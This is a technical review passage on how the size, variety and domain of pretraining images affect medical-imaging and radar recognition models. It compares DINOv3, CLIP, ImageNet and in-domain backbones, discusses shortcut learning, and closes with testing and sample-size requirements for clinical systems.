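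DINOv3's training images were also curated, but by software instead of human checkers, and the software's selection criteria came partly from ImageNet. Comparing ImageNet with DINOv3 therefore doesn't test curated against uncurated data. The satellite version of DINOv3 was trained on images that are closer to an uncurated collection.

### Variety and robustness after fine-tuning

One argument for web images is that a network pretrained on images of more kinds of things should cope better with new conditions. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* by changing one property of the pretraining images at a time. They fine-tuned each network on 129,809 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, labelled with 182 species, then tested it on new photographs from the same cameras and from other cameras.

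A network that does better on familiar cameras usually does better on new ones too, so the team measured effective robustness, which removes that effect:

effective robustness = score on new cameras − score predicted from familiar cameras

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of many reference networks. If networks that score 45 on familiar cameras typically score 30 on new ones, a network that scores 45 on the familiar cameras but 34 on the new ones has an effective robustness of 4.

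The number of pretraining images mattered most. With 5,000 images, the networks were about as robust as networks trained from random weights, and with 25,000 they were clearly better. Variety made little difference. With the total fixed, using four times as many classes had the same effect as using four times as many images per class. Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 or so classes of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals, although the task was to recognise animals. Computer-generated fractals worked much worse than photographs.

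However, the team also fine-tuned CLIP models, which had learned from 15 million to 400 million captioned web images, and these fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. More images could raise the scores, but after about a million they no longer raised effective robustness. CLIP also trains differently, so this is only weak evidence that the benefit levels off.

These results all concern one wildlife task. Ramanujan and colleagues note that on fMoW, a dataset of satellite images, pretrained and randomly initialized networks do not fall on separate lines. Any robustness that ImageNet pretraining adds on wildlife photographs may therefore not carry over to satellite images, let alone radar.

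### From one million photographs to 300 million

Before DINOv2, Google researchers had tried larger photograph collections on medical images. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021) compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on its full 14-million-image version and on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million web images with noisy labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions.

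Mustafa and colleagues' best network, pretrained on JFT-300M, beat a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 by 1.2 points of AUROC on both mammograms and chest X-rays, and by 5.3 points of accuracy on skin images. It also had about 15 times as many weights, so the gains can't be attributed to the extra images alone. Networks pretrained on 14 million images did nearly as well on the medical tasks as those pretrained on 300 million, although the larger collection had produced better results on ordinary photographs. They concluded that pretraining on still more photographs might bring limited returns in medicine.

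### Where frozen DINOv3 works and where it fails

In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest medical test of DINOv3. They kept the backbone frozen throughout and trained only small parts on top of it. For three-dimensional scans, they ran each slice through the backbone separately and combined the features.

| Images and task | Measure | Frozen DINOv3 | Medical comparison |
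|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | AUROC | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUROC | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest CT, 18 findings | AUROC | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Lymph node slides, cancer | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |
| Whole-body PET/CT, tumour outlines | Dice | 0.145 | 0.625 (VSmTrans) |
| Electron microscopy, neuron outlines | Error, lower is better | 1.78 | 0.57 (CAD) |

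DINOv3 roughly matches BiomedCLIP on X-rays, which is impressive because BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million figures and captions from medical articles. The CT result is harder to judge because CT-CLIP had only about 50,000 training examples.

Larger web collections fail most clearly on the microscope slides, since every backbone in that comparison was frozen and had the same kind of classifier on top. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.842, so over a billion extra web images did not improve the result. UNI, which was pretrained on pathology slides with the method behind DINOv2, scored much higher. For this kind of image, an archive from the target instrument is plainly the better of the two proposals.

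The other failures are weaker evidence about the photographs. PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. The best PET networks had trained all their weights on the task, which makes the comparison uneven, and the electron microscopy comparison is uneven in the same way. When Liu and colleagues gave DINOv3 only the CT half of each PET/CT scan, its Dice score was zero because it labelled practically no tumour correctly. That looks more like a failure to train the small added network than a measurement of what the features contain.

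Other tasks fall in between, with DINOv3 usable but not the best choice. On each of ten sets of CT and MRI scans, the large version scored 3 to 13 Dice points below nnU-Net, a standard network trained to outline organs and tumours. In aligning heart MRI scans, a hand-designed set of features scored 0.750 alone, compared with 0.738 for VoxelMorph, a widely used network. Adding features from DINOv3's base version raised the hand-designed set's score to 0.759, but adding those from the small or large version instead lowered it to slightly below 0.750.

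Liu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on photographs learns about shapes, which matter in X-rays and CT, but learns less about the fine texture of cells or the activity that PET measures. This fits the table fairly well, though it doesn't explain why larger versions of DINOv3 were much better at outlining neurons but no better at reading slides.

### Chest X-rays at two resolutions

Fine-tuning changes the comparison. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, trained every weight on seven datasets with 816,183 X-rays in all. These are the average AUROCs, in per cent, over the six adult datasets:

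| Network and image width | ImageNet | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 224 pixels | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Transformer, 512 pixels | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| ConvNeXt, 224 pixels | 83.8 | not tested | 84.4 |
| ConvNeXt, 512 pixels | 85.3 | not tested | 86.0 |

At 224 pixels, DINOv3 was no better than DINOv2, despite having about 12 times as many pretraining images. It did better at 512 pixels, mostly on small spots and findings with subtle edges. DINOv3's training includes a stage on high-resolution images, which may explain the improvement better than the size of its collection does. For ConvNeXt with ordinary ImageNet weights, going from 224 to 512 pixels added 1.5 points, more than twice the 0.7 gained by replacing ImageNet with DINOv3. Increasing the resolution to 1,024 pixels rarely helped and sometimes hurt performance. On X-rays of children, neither the choice of starting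 weights nor raising the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels made a measurable difference, but the ImageNet transformer lost 7.9 points between 512 and 1,024 pixels.

The team also froze the largest DINOv3 model, which has nearly 7 billion parameters, and trained a small classifier on it. At 512 pixels, it scored 78.9% on CheXpert. A ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 82.5% when fine-tuned from DINOv3 weights and 81.6% when fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The ImageNet ConvNeXt also outscored the frozen model on the other datasets for which the paper's text reports the frozen model's score. A hospital that can fine-tune a modest network therefore has little reason to use the much larger frozen one.

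Labelling errors may also erase DINOv3's advantage, which matters for hospitals that plan to label their archives automatically. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues corrupted 40% of the training labels in one dataset, the DINOv3 transformer fell from 90.3% to 77.9%, while the ImageNet one fell only from 86.4% to 80.7%. Real labelling errors are less random, so DINOv3 might keep its lead in practice.

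### Reconstructing MRI scans

Web-trained models can also help to produce a scan. An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, not its pixels, and a faster scan skips many of them. A reconstruction network estimates the missing ones in repeated steps:

k_(t+1) = k_t − μM(k_t − k̃) + G(k_t)

Here k_t is the current estimate, k̃ holds the real measurements, M keeps only the frequencies the scanner measured, and μ is a learned step size. The middle term moves the estimate closer to the measurements. G corrects the current image using learned information about how images should look.

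In *Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?*, Hashmi, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026) built a reconstruction network, G, around a frozen CLIP, DINOv2 or BiomedCLIP backbone and trained the rest on heart scans. They used structural similarity, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction, to compare each version with E2E-VarNet, a network trained entirely on MRI.

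On heart scans with a tenfold speed-up, E2E-VarNet scored 0.942, while CLIP, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2 each scored about 0.92. The team then tested the same networks on knee scans, with fewer of the low frequencies that carry an image's broad outlines. CLIP scored 0.658, BiomedCLIP 0.655, E2E-VarNet 0.629 and DINOv2 0.624. The order was similar on brain scans, except that BiomedCLIP was slightly ahead of CLIP. At a fourfold speed-up, E2E-VarNet scored highest on both knees and brains.

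CLIP's advantage therefore appears only where every reconstruction is poor. It may not come from pretraining on web photographs, because the networks with frozen backbones had nearly twice as many trainable weights as E2E-VarNet, and Hashmi and colleagues did not report results for the same design with a randomly initialized backbone. They suspect that DINOv2 did worse because it never learned from captions, but their experiment didn't test this.

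### Satellite photographs for eye scans

In August 2026, Budimir and colleagues reported something odder than any of this. On most of their eye-imaging tasks, the satellite version of DINOv3 beat the web version of the same size, though it had learned from fewer than a third as many images. The team froze both and, for outlining tasks, trained a single linear layer on top. These are some of the Dice scores, in per cent:

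| Images and structure | Web | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, vessels | 60.6 | 60.5 |
| Retinal photographs, average of lesions and optic disc | 45.7 | 48.0 |
| Ultra-widefield photographs, vessels | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| Ultra-widefield photographs, bleeding | 37.3 | 42.5 |
| High-magnification scans, capillaries | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| OCT, nerve fibre layer | 85.3 | 87.6 |

Ultra-widefield photographs cover up to 200° of the retina, while the high-magnification scans can cover as little as 2°. The satellite version also did better at outlining arteries and veins in OCT angiography, which maps blood flow.

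Budimir and colleagues attribute this to domain alignment. Rivers and roads in satellite images branch like blood vessels in a retina, and trees and houses are small and scattered, like spots of disease.

The results give mixed support to the idea that the gains come mainly from the resemblance between rivers and vessels. The capillary result fits this explanation, but the two versions tied on vessels in ordinary retinal photographs, where a clear gain would be expected. The gain on ultra-widefield vessels is uncertain because that dataset has 15 images, of which only four or five were for testing. The largest gain in the table is for bleeding, which does not resemble a river.

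The OCT results are the best test, since these cross-sections show a stack of bands. The satellite version outlined all eight bands better than the web version did. Explaining this by a resemblance between the bands and roads would be loose enough to fit almost any result. On the same kind of scan, the web version was better on three of five types of damage caused by macular degeneration, including fluid inside the retina, where it led by 3.4 points. It also graded swelling more accurately (86.2% against 83.9%).

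A simpler possibility is that satellite training produces features that preserve the exact position of edges. Satellite photographs have a fixed scale and detail throughout, while a web photograph often has one large subject that a network can recognise without locating its edges precisely. Such features would help with bands, capillaries and small lesions, whether or not these resemble anything on the ground. This explanation would also fit the satellite version's worse results on every radar vehicle task, since those tasks only required identifying the vehicle. But it doesn't explain why the satellite version also did better at grading diabetic eye disease from both kinds of retinal photograph, so neither account explains all the results.

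On retinal photographs, the original RETFound averaged 43.2% on lesions and the optic disc and scored 57.0% on vessels, below both versions of DINOv3. A newer RETFound started from the web version of DINOv3 and was trained further on 904,000 retinal photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It scored 42.4% and 54.6%, so further training on a large archive of the right kind of image made the frozen features worse at these tasks.

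The images are probably not the cause. Budimir and colleagues point out that the newer RETFound was built for classification, without two parts of DINOv3's training that preserve fine detail, one of them the high-resolution stage. On OCT grading, the original RETFound, trained on OCT scans, scored highest, at 88.9%. An archive can evidently help with one task and hurt another, depending on how the network is trained on it. Fine-tuning might also remove much of the difference, as it did for chest X-rays and radar, but the team tested only frozen backbones.

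### Medical images inside web collections

Liu and colleagues describe DINOv3 as trained exclusively on non-medical data. Its training images were not collected for medical use, but it is hard to verify that none are medical, because the web images came from Instagram, where people post their X-rays and pregnancy scans. If one image in 10,000 were medical, the web collection would hold about 169,000 medical images, more than all of ChestX-ray14. Meta has published neither the collection nor a count of the medical images in it. The count also depends on how Meta selected images. Retrieving images similar to ImageNet photographs would tend to leave scans out, while sampling evenly across clusters could make scans more common in the collection than they are on Instagram. The collection probably contains far fewer radar images, but nobody has reported that number either.

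Leaked test images would be a more serious problem. The DINOv2 team removed near-duplicates of its own benchmarks' test images from the pretraining data, but those benchmarks were mostly photographs. Public medical datasets have been online for years, and a web crawl could collect copies of their images from articles and tutorials. Leaked images can raise scores even without labels, as Inkawhich found when he added unlabelled benchmark images to a radar model's pretraining data. Those images were a large share of the total, though, and a few thousand X-rays among a billion photographs would presumably have much less effect.

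The chest X-ray study allows a rough check for leakage, because one of its datasets is an internal collection from the university hospital in Aachen and should not be on the web. DINOv3's lead over ImageNet was smallest on that dataset, at 0.1 points with ConvNeXt at 512 pixels, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 on the five public adult datasets. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would the choice of findings. DINOv3 helps most with small findings, and the Aachen labels include an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs but no small nodules. Comparing the same findings across all six datasets would be a fairer check.

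Separating the effects of size, variety and similarity to the target images would take new pretraining runs with the same network, method and number of training steps. The eye-imaging result needs at least one more model, trained on 493 million randomly chosen web images, to remove the differences in size and selection between the two versions of DINOv3. A fuller experiment could start with a million web images, after removing any scans and radar images found among them. One set of runs would increase the number of images while keeping the mix of subjects the same. A second would keep the number fixed but draw the images from more or fewer clusters. A third would replace 1%, 10% or all of the images with ones from the target sensor. Each model would then need to be tested both frozen and fine-tuned, alongside a network with random weights, on images that have never been online.

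## Failures that a good average score can hide

Two networks with the same average score can make different mistakes, and one may do much worse than the other when the scanner or the patients change. Researchers have exposed such differences by adding misleading clues to images, hiding parts of them, and testing on data from other hospitals and age groups.

### Shortcuts planted in CT slices and X-rays

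A shortcut predicts the label in the training images without being a sign of the disease. Real shortcuts are hard to study because nobody has a full list of the ones in a dataset, so Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, planted their own. They fine-tuned convolutional networks to find lung masses in CT slices and chest X-rays, starting from either ImageNet or RadImageNet weights. (On ordinary accuracy, ImageNet had often been slightly ahead.)

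Three of the shortcuts changed the image. The first added a small tag with letters, like those that imaging equipment adds. The second was a filter that removed the finest detail, as some scanner makers' software does, and the third added a slight grain like that of a low-dose scan. The effects of the filter and the grain were too weak to see. For the fourth, the team chose X-rays so that patients with partly collapsed lungs were more often women.

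The team planted each shortcut in a fraction p of the diseased training images, with p ranging from 0 to 1. At p = 1, a network could classify every training image correctly from the shortcut alone. The team then tested each network on ordinary images, which followed the same pattern as the training images, and on a reversed set, in which the shortcut appeared in all the healthy images instead. A network that relies on masses should do about equally well on both tests, while one that relies on the shortcut will rate healthy patients in the reversed set as more likely to have the disease than sick ones.

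On CT slices, the ImageNet network's AUROC in the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the tag became a more reliable clue. At 0.02, the network ranked a slice with a mass and one without in the wrong order 98 times in 100. The RadImageNet network's score fell to 0.22. With the smoothing filter, the ImageNet network's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01 and the RadImageNet network's from 0.83 to 0.60.

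The ordinary test did not reveal this. On the X-rays, the two networks had similar scores, and those scores rose as the shortcut became more reliable. The tag was on the same kind of patient in training and testing, so a network that had learned only to find the tag still gave the right answers. A developer choosing between training runs by test score would have picked the runs with the strongest shortcut.

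Checking the answers image by image might not have helped either. *From Cats to CTs* (Juodelyte, 2024) reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet and RadImageNet learned different internal features on ordinary medical tasks but made similar mistakes.

Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that letters help to recognise some ImageNet classes, such as computer keyboards, so an ImageNet network is quick to use them. In RadImageNet, letters don't consistently go with any label. This could explain the tag, but it is less convincing for a smoothing filter that nobody can see. And on the CT slices, networks that started from random weights did about as badly as the ImageNet ones, although they had never learned from a photograph. The result is therefore better evidence that radiology pretraining gives some protection than that photographs create the weakness. (On the X-rays, the random networks seemed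 immune to the tag, but mainly because they tended to call every patient healthy.)

The protection was also inconsistent. Both kinds of network relied heavily on the grain in X-rays, but the RadImageNet network did better in CT. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, which may explain the difference. When the shortcut was the patient's gender, the gap between the two kinds of network was smaller, though still statistically significant. Even the better result with the tag, 0.22, was far worse than guessing.

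The experiments were small, with 248 X-rays or 500 CT slices for the lung-mass tasks, and did not include transformers. All the networks trained at the same low learning rate, and the RadImageNet ones took about twice as many passes (141 versus 72), so slower learning may explain part of their apparent resistance. Most hospitals would not have a shortcut that marks every sick patient, but the scores began to fall well before the shortcut was that extreme.

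A planted shortcut can only test for a problem that someone has thought of. *Mask of truth* (Sourget et al., 2024) uses medical knowledge of which parts of an image matter and measures how sensitive a model is to the rest, without requiring labels for possible shortcuts in advance.

### Radar networks and the ground around the vehicle

Hiding parts of the image has also exposed the best-known shortcut in radar, the clutter (echoes from the ground around a vehicle) in MSTAR. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Mousa Shaya traces the first warnings to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images had the same clutter.

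Shaya repeated the test in November 2026 with a modern ImageNet-pretrained network, ConvNeXt. He cropped each image to 128 × 128 pixels and blacked out the central 96 × 96, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames classified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types. Accuracy was 99.1% with the whole image and 98.5% with only a 64-pixel square around the vehicle.

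A network can therefore score high from the vehicle alone and fairly high, at 73.3%, from the ground clutter alone. The 73.3% shows that the clutter can identify the vehicle, but not how much a network uses the clutter when it can see both, because a network that sees only the clutter has nothing else to learn from.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the clutter C, the target T and its radar shadow S. Let v be the network's score for the correct vehicle when it sees only the listed regions and faint noise fills the others. The clutter's contribution is

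⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

This is the average amount that the clutter adds to the score over all six orders in which the regions could appear. Dividing it by the total size of the three contributions gives the clutter's share.

The share, which reflects how much a network relied on the ground, ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. AM-CNN had the lowest share and a test accuracy of 97.2%. A small ConvNeXt had the highest share and also the highest accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer comparing only accuracy would choose it.

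The networks use clutter partly because a vehicle's brightness relative to its surroundings differs between vehicle types but is nearly the same in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter to remove this clue, the clutter's share of the influence on the networks' decisions fell, but the larger networks still used its texture. Even on grass, the height, density and moisture of the vegetation can change how the ground reflects radar.

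Pretraining on photographs reduced the problem in one case but did not solve it. The ConvNeXt used clutter less with pretrained weights than without them, and its test accuracy rose from 55% to 98%. Its clutter share was still the largest of the eight models.

The newer ATRNet-STAR allows the same shortcut, although it covers several scenes, partly to avoid MSTAR's bias. With the vehicle blacked out, Shaya's network scored 63.3% on the random split of 40 vehicle types, where guessing gives 2.5%. When he trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on cluttered ones, the one given whole images scored 22.8% and the one given only the vehicle scored 30.8%. The higher score without the background is strong evidence that the background had misled the first network.

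Shaya then compared the ConvNeXt with SARATR-X, which had further training on radar images. Both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2%, about six points more than the ConvNeXt, and it led by about four points on ATRNet-STAR. He concludes that radar pretraining makes the shortcut stronger, possibly because filling in hidden patches teaches a network a lot about terrain.

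This seems to be the opposite of the medical result, in which pretraining on scans gave some protection. However, the radar comparison shows that SARATR-X learns better from the ground when it has nothing else, which doesn't establish that it relies on the ground more when the vehicle is visible. The two networks also differ in design. Applying a measurement like Li and colleagues' to both networks would test that reliance more directly.

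The same study has a clearer example of a misleading average. Shaya trained a network on images of all 40 vehicle types from a depression angle of 15° and tested it at 60°, where its accuracy was 22.4%. He then added training images at 60° for 30 of the types, keeping the total number of images per type fixed. Accuracy on those 30 rose to 68.6%, which brings the average over all 40 to about 54%. But accuracy on the ten types with no training images at 60° fell to 9.0%. The network misclassified nearly 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned that any vehicle seen from 60° must be one of those 30.

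### Outlining lesions at other hospitals

In medical imaging, the equivalent of a new scene is a new hospital. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (November 2026), Kutlusan and Li compared an adapted web-trained network with networks trained from random weights on three outlining tasks: polyps in colonoscopy images, lesions in breast ultrasound, and skin lesions in close-up photographs.

The web-trained network was the smallest DINOv2, with 22 million weights, adapted with LoRA. The comparison was with two versions of the U-Net, the standard design for outlining structures in medical images. A U-Net shrinks the image to identify what is in it, then enlarges the result, using detail saved while shrinking it to place the edges. The plain version had 7.8 million weights. The other added shortcut connections within its layers and generally did slightly worse on images from outside the training source.

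The table gives the Dice score, which measures overlap, and a boundary score, both as percentages. The boundary score is the share of each outline that lies near the other outline, within about 1% of the image's width.

| Test images | U-Net, Dice | DINOv2, Dice | U-Net, boundary | DINOv2, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, Kvasir (same source) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 68.2 | 64.9 |
| Polyps, CVC-ClinicDB (same source) | 88.0 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
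| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | 73.8 | 76.9 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Polyps, ETIS | 63.2 | 69.8 | 49.6 | 47.8 |
| Breast, BUSI (same source) | 81.8 | 80.3 | 55.1 | 43.8 |
| Breast, BrEaST | 65.5 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 33.8 |
| Breast, BUS-UCLM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 37.3 | 34.9 |
| Skin, PH2 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 34.1 | 38.6 |

DINOv2 had a higher Dice score than both U-Nets on all eight test sets from other sources, although neither DINOv2 nor the U-Nets had a consistent lead on images from the training source. Three of the eight sets are weaker evidence, because one consists of 60 polyp images that also appear in CVC-ColonDB, and two skin sets came from the same archive as the training images. The table shows the other five. On PH2, DINOv2's lead over the plain U-Net is smaller than the 1.3-point difference that Kutlusan and Li saw between two runs of the same model.

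The lead on breast ultrasound and polyps is large enough to matter to a hospital, because most hospitals that use such a model will not have supplied the images it was trained on. The lead was even larger when there were few labeled images. With 130 polyp training images, DINOv2 beat the second U-Net by 10 points on images from the same source and by 19 points on images from other sources.

DINOv2's average score also hid its failure to mark anything on 13 polyp images, ten of them in CVC-ColonDB, although every image contained a polyp. The plain U-Net left no images blank, and the other U-Net left four. Ten blanks among CVC-ColonDB's 380 images can lower the average by less than three points, but each may lead a doctor to overlook a growth that could later become cancer. When trained on only 130 images, DINOv2 left 58 of the 380 blank, while the other U-Net left none.

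The missed polyps were mostly small. Kutlusan and Li collected 94 images on which at least one version of DINOv2 marked nothing. The plain U-Net's average Dice on these images was 0.37. The U-Net often found part of the polyp, which would at least draw a doctor's attention to the right place.

The U-Nets were not clearly safer overall. On the smallest third of the external polyps, DINOv2 still had a slightly higher average Dice, 56.0% against 54.2%. It also had fewer almost complete failures, with Dice below 0.1 on 48 external polyp images, compared with 54 for the plain U-Net, and on 31 breast images, compared with 57. The U-Nets more often marked healthy tissue as well as the lesion. Every test image contained a lesion, so the study couldn't measure how often a network that always marks something would raise a false alarm in a healthy patient.

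Boundary scores matter when a doctor needs an accurate edge to decide whether a lesion has grown since the last scan or how much tissue to remove. A rough outline in the right place may not be good enough for those decisions. The U-Nets had better boundary scores on all three same-source sets and on four of the eight external ones.

Image resolution probably explains much of the difference. DINOv2 divided each 224-pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, so a lesion that fills 1% of the image covers two or three patches. The team added only a tiny output layer, which could not draw an edge finer than the grid. On the skin images, which were 392 pixels wide, DINOv2 had the better boundary score on all three sets. When the team reduced those images to 224 pixels, the second U-Net scored better on all three. A larger image or a better output layer might fix the edges, and perhaps the blanks,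 without changing the pretrained weights.

It is harder to determine how much of the external lead came from pretraining, because the study did not train a DINOv2 from random weights. DINOv2's features were not enough by themselves. With a frozen backbone, the model averaged 61.4% on the external polyp sets, well below the plain U-Net's 73.7%.

### From adults to children

Changing the patient group can reduce a network's accuracy as much as changing the hospital. Children's chests have different proportions from adults', and some diseases look different in children. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (October 2026) adapted eight pretrained networks to adult chest X-rays only, then tested them on both adults and children. The networks had to recognise pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumours, other diseases, and the absence of any finding.

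Four of the networks had learned from general images and four from medical ones. These are the AUROCs in per cent, first with a linear layer on the frozen backbone and then after full fine-tuning:

| Network | Pretraining | Adults, frozen | Children, frozen | Adults, fine-tuned | Children, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 77.6 | 56.1 | 88.4 | 66.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 74.4 | 46.8 | 75.4 | 50.8 |
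| CLIP | Web images and captions | 73.2 | 53.0 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | Web images | 83.4 | 57.2 | 84.7 | 71.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from medical articles | 85.4 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 71.8 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 92.0 | 79.3 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 80.7 | 39.2 | 87.9 | 68.2 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 92.3 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 78.8 |

Every network scored at least ten points lower on children than on adults, and the adult score was a poor guide to the size of the drop. With frozen backbones, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP were two points apart on adults and 18 apart on children. After fine-tuning, DenseNet-121 beat DINOv2 by nearly four points on adults but trailed it by nearly five on children, although DenseNet's score on children varied widely between runs.

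Medical pretraining improved results on children on average, but it did not make fine-tuned networks much less sensitive to the change from adults to children. With frozen backbones, the four medical networks averaged 68.2% on children and the four general ones averaged 53.3%. Fine-tuning raised these averages to 73.8% and 64.2%. Most of the medical networks' advantage was already present in adults. After fine-tuning, the general networks CLIP and DINOv2 scored 13 to 14 points lower on children than on adults. This drop was slightly smaller than that of any medical network, though the medical networks had started from higher adult scores.

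The closest comparison is between DINOv2 and RAD-DINO, which have the same design and number of weights. On children, RAD-DINO led by 22 points with frozen backbones and by about eight after fine-tuning, and its own score hardly changed between adaptation methods. The two models differ in training method as well as training data, so Inácio and colleagues do not attribute the whole lead to training on X-rays.

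Medical pretraining doesn't guarantee good performance on every patient group. BioViL-T was pretrained on chest X-rays and their reports, but with a frozen backbone it scored 80.7% on adults and 39.2% on children, which is worse than guessing. It was the only one of the four medical networks with a convolutional backbone. That may have contributed, but the networks also differed in other ways, so this experiment can't isolate the backbone's effect.

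Fine-tuning could also lower performance on children while raising it on adults. MedCLIP gained 0.4 points on adults and lost 2.8 on children, and BiomedCLIP gained 0.6 and lost 3.2. For both models, a hospital that used adult X-rays to choose between the frozen and fine-tuned versions would have picked the one that did worse on children.

The adult and child X-rays came from different datasets, so age was not the only difference between them. Up to three radiologists contributed to each adult training label, while a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. Some of the diseases also had few child cases, and each disease counts equally in the average, so a handful of images can change the score noticeably. The losses are real for anyone who moves a model between these datasets, but they may overstate the effect of age.

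### Weaknesses that systems share

Public pretrained weights raise a security problem too, because many systems start from the same file. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether attacks, meaning small, deliberate changes to an image that mislead one medical classifier, also mislead another. On eye photographs and chest X-rays, attacks carried over more often when both classifiers had started from ImageNet weights. On eye photographs, with two networks of the same design, attacks reduced the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00 when both had started from ImageNet weights and from 0.86 to 0.44 when both had started from random ones. The effect was reversed in the main tests on lymph node images, where ImageNet weights had not improved accuracy. Attacks also carried over less well when the two networks had learned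 from different data, and the study covered only two convolutional designs and three kinds of image. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that attacks on medical classifiers carried over between vision transformers 91% to 93% of the time and between convolutional networks 72% to 82% of the time, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights.

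## What must be tested before relying on a pretrained model

Published comparisons can help an engineer choose starting weights, but they don't give the error rate of the finished system. A clinic needs to know how many tumours its system will miss among its own patients, and an air force needs to know how often its system will mistake a civilian truck for a military one. Either mistake can kill people, and only tests under the conditions in which the system will be used can measure how often it happens.

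### Claims about pretraining and claims about the finished system

Experiments can support the claim that pretraining reduces the number of labelled images or training steps a network needs to reach a given score. Engineers can check both savings on their own task by plotting the score against the number of labelled images or steps. If the savings are smaller than expected, they lose mostly time and money.

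Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the system flags, depends on the labels used in fine-tuning, the patients, the scanner and the alarm threshold, none of which pretraining determines. The same is true of error rates in particular groups of patients and performance with a new sensor. In Inkawhich's radar experiments, models that started from the same weights reached near-perfect accuracy on a random split of the data but 23% when the surroundings changed.

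A high AUROC doesn't establish sensitivity either, because it measures only how well the network ranks patients. Suppose a clinic follows up everyone who scores above 0.5, and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a patient with cancer who would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and isn't followed up.

### The minimum comparison

A developer choosing a backbone should train at least four networks on the same target images and test them on the same held-out cases. Each network tests a different explanation of the results.

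| Network | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Small network, random weights | The labelled images were enough without any pretraining |
| ImageNet backbone, all weights fine-tuned | Photographs looked useless only because the backbone was frozen |
| Web-scale backbone such as DINOv3, also adapted | ImageNet was just too small |
| In-domain backbone | The pretraining images were of the wrong kind |

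If the small network matches the other three, the developer can use it and save computing. If all four reach the same disappointing score, the labels or the task are probably the limit, as may be the case on CheXpert, and collecting a million more scans for pretraining would not be worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the in-domain backbone clearly outperformed the others.

The small network differs from the others in both design and starting weights, so showing that pretraining caused a gain requires a fifth run, with the best-performing backbone trained from random weights. Many of the radar and medical studies lack this run. A hospital that only wants the best available system does not need this run.

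Equal tuning effort means giving each network the same number of attempts at finding good settings, rather than the same settings. A learning rate that suits one set of weights can work poorly for another, which may be why studies of RadImageNet disagree. The developer might allow 20 attempts per network, choose among them on validation data, and use the test set once, at the end. This procedure still slightly favours ImageNet backbones, since engineers have spent a decade working out which settings suit them.

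Each network also needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose the AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With three runs of each network, the difference between two averages has to be about 1.1 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with five runs about 0.7. Many published gains on chest X-rays are about that size.

Training with more random seeds does not make up for testing on too few patients. If ten runs of a network are all tested on the same 200 patients, the average result still reflects whatever is unusual about those patients.

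### How many cases a sensitivity estimate needs

Suppose a developer expects a sensitivity of 95% and wants to estimate it to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of positive cases is

n = z² · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² = 202.8, or 203 people who have the disease. If 1% of the people screened have it, the developer needs to screen about 20,300. That is nearly twice the number of images in the mammogram dataset that Matsoukas and colleagues used, and more than five times the number in their retinal dataset.

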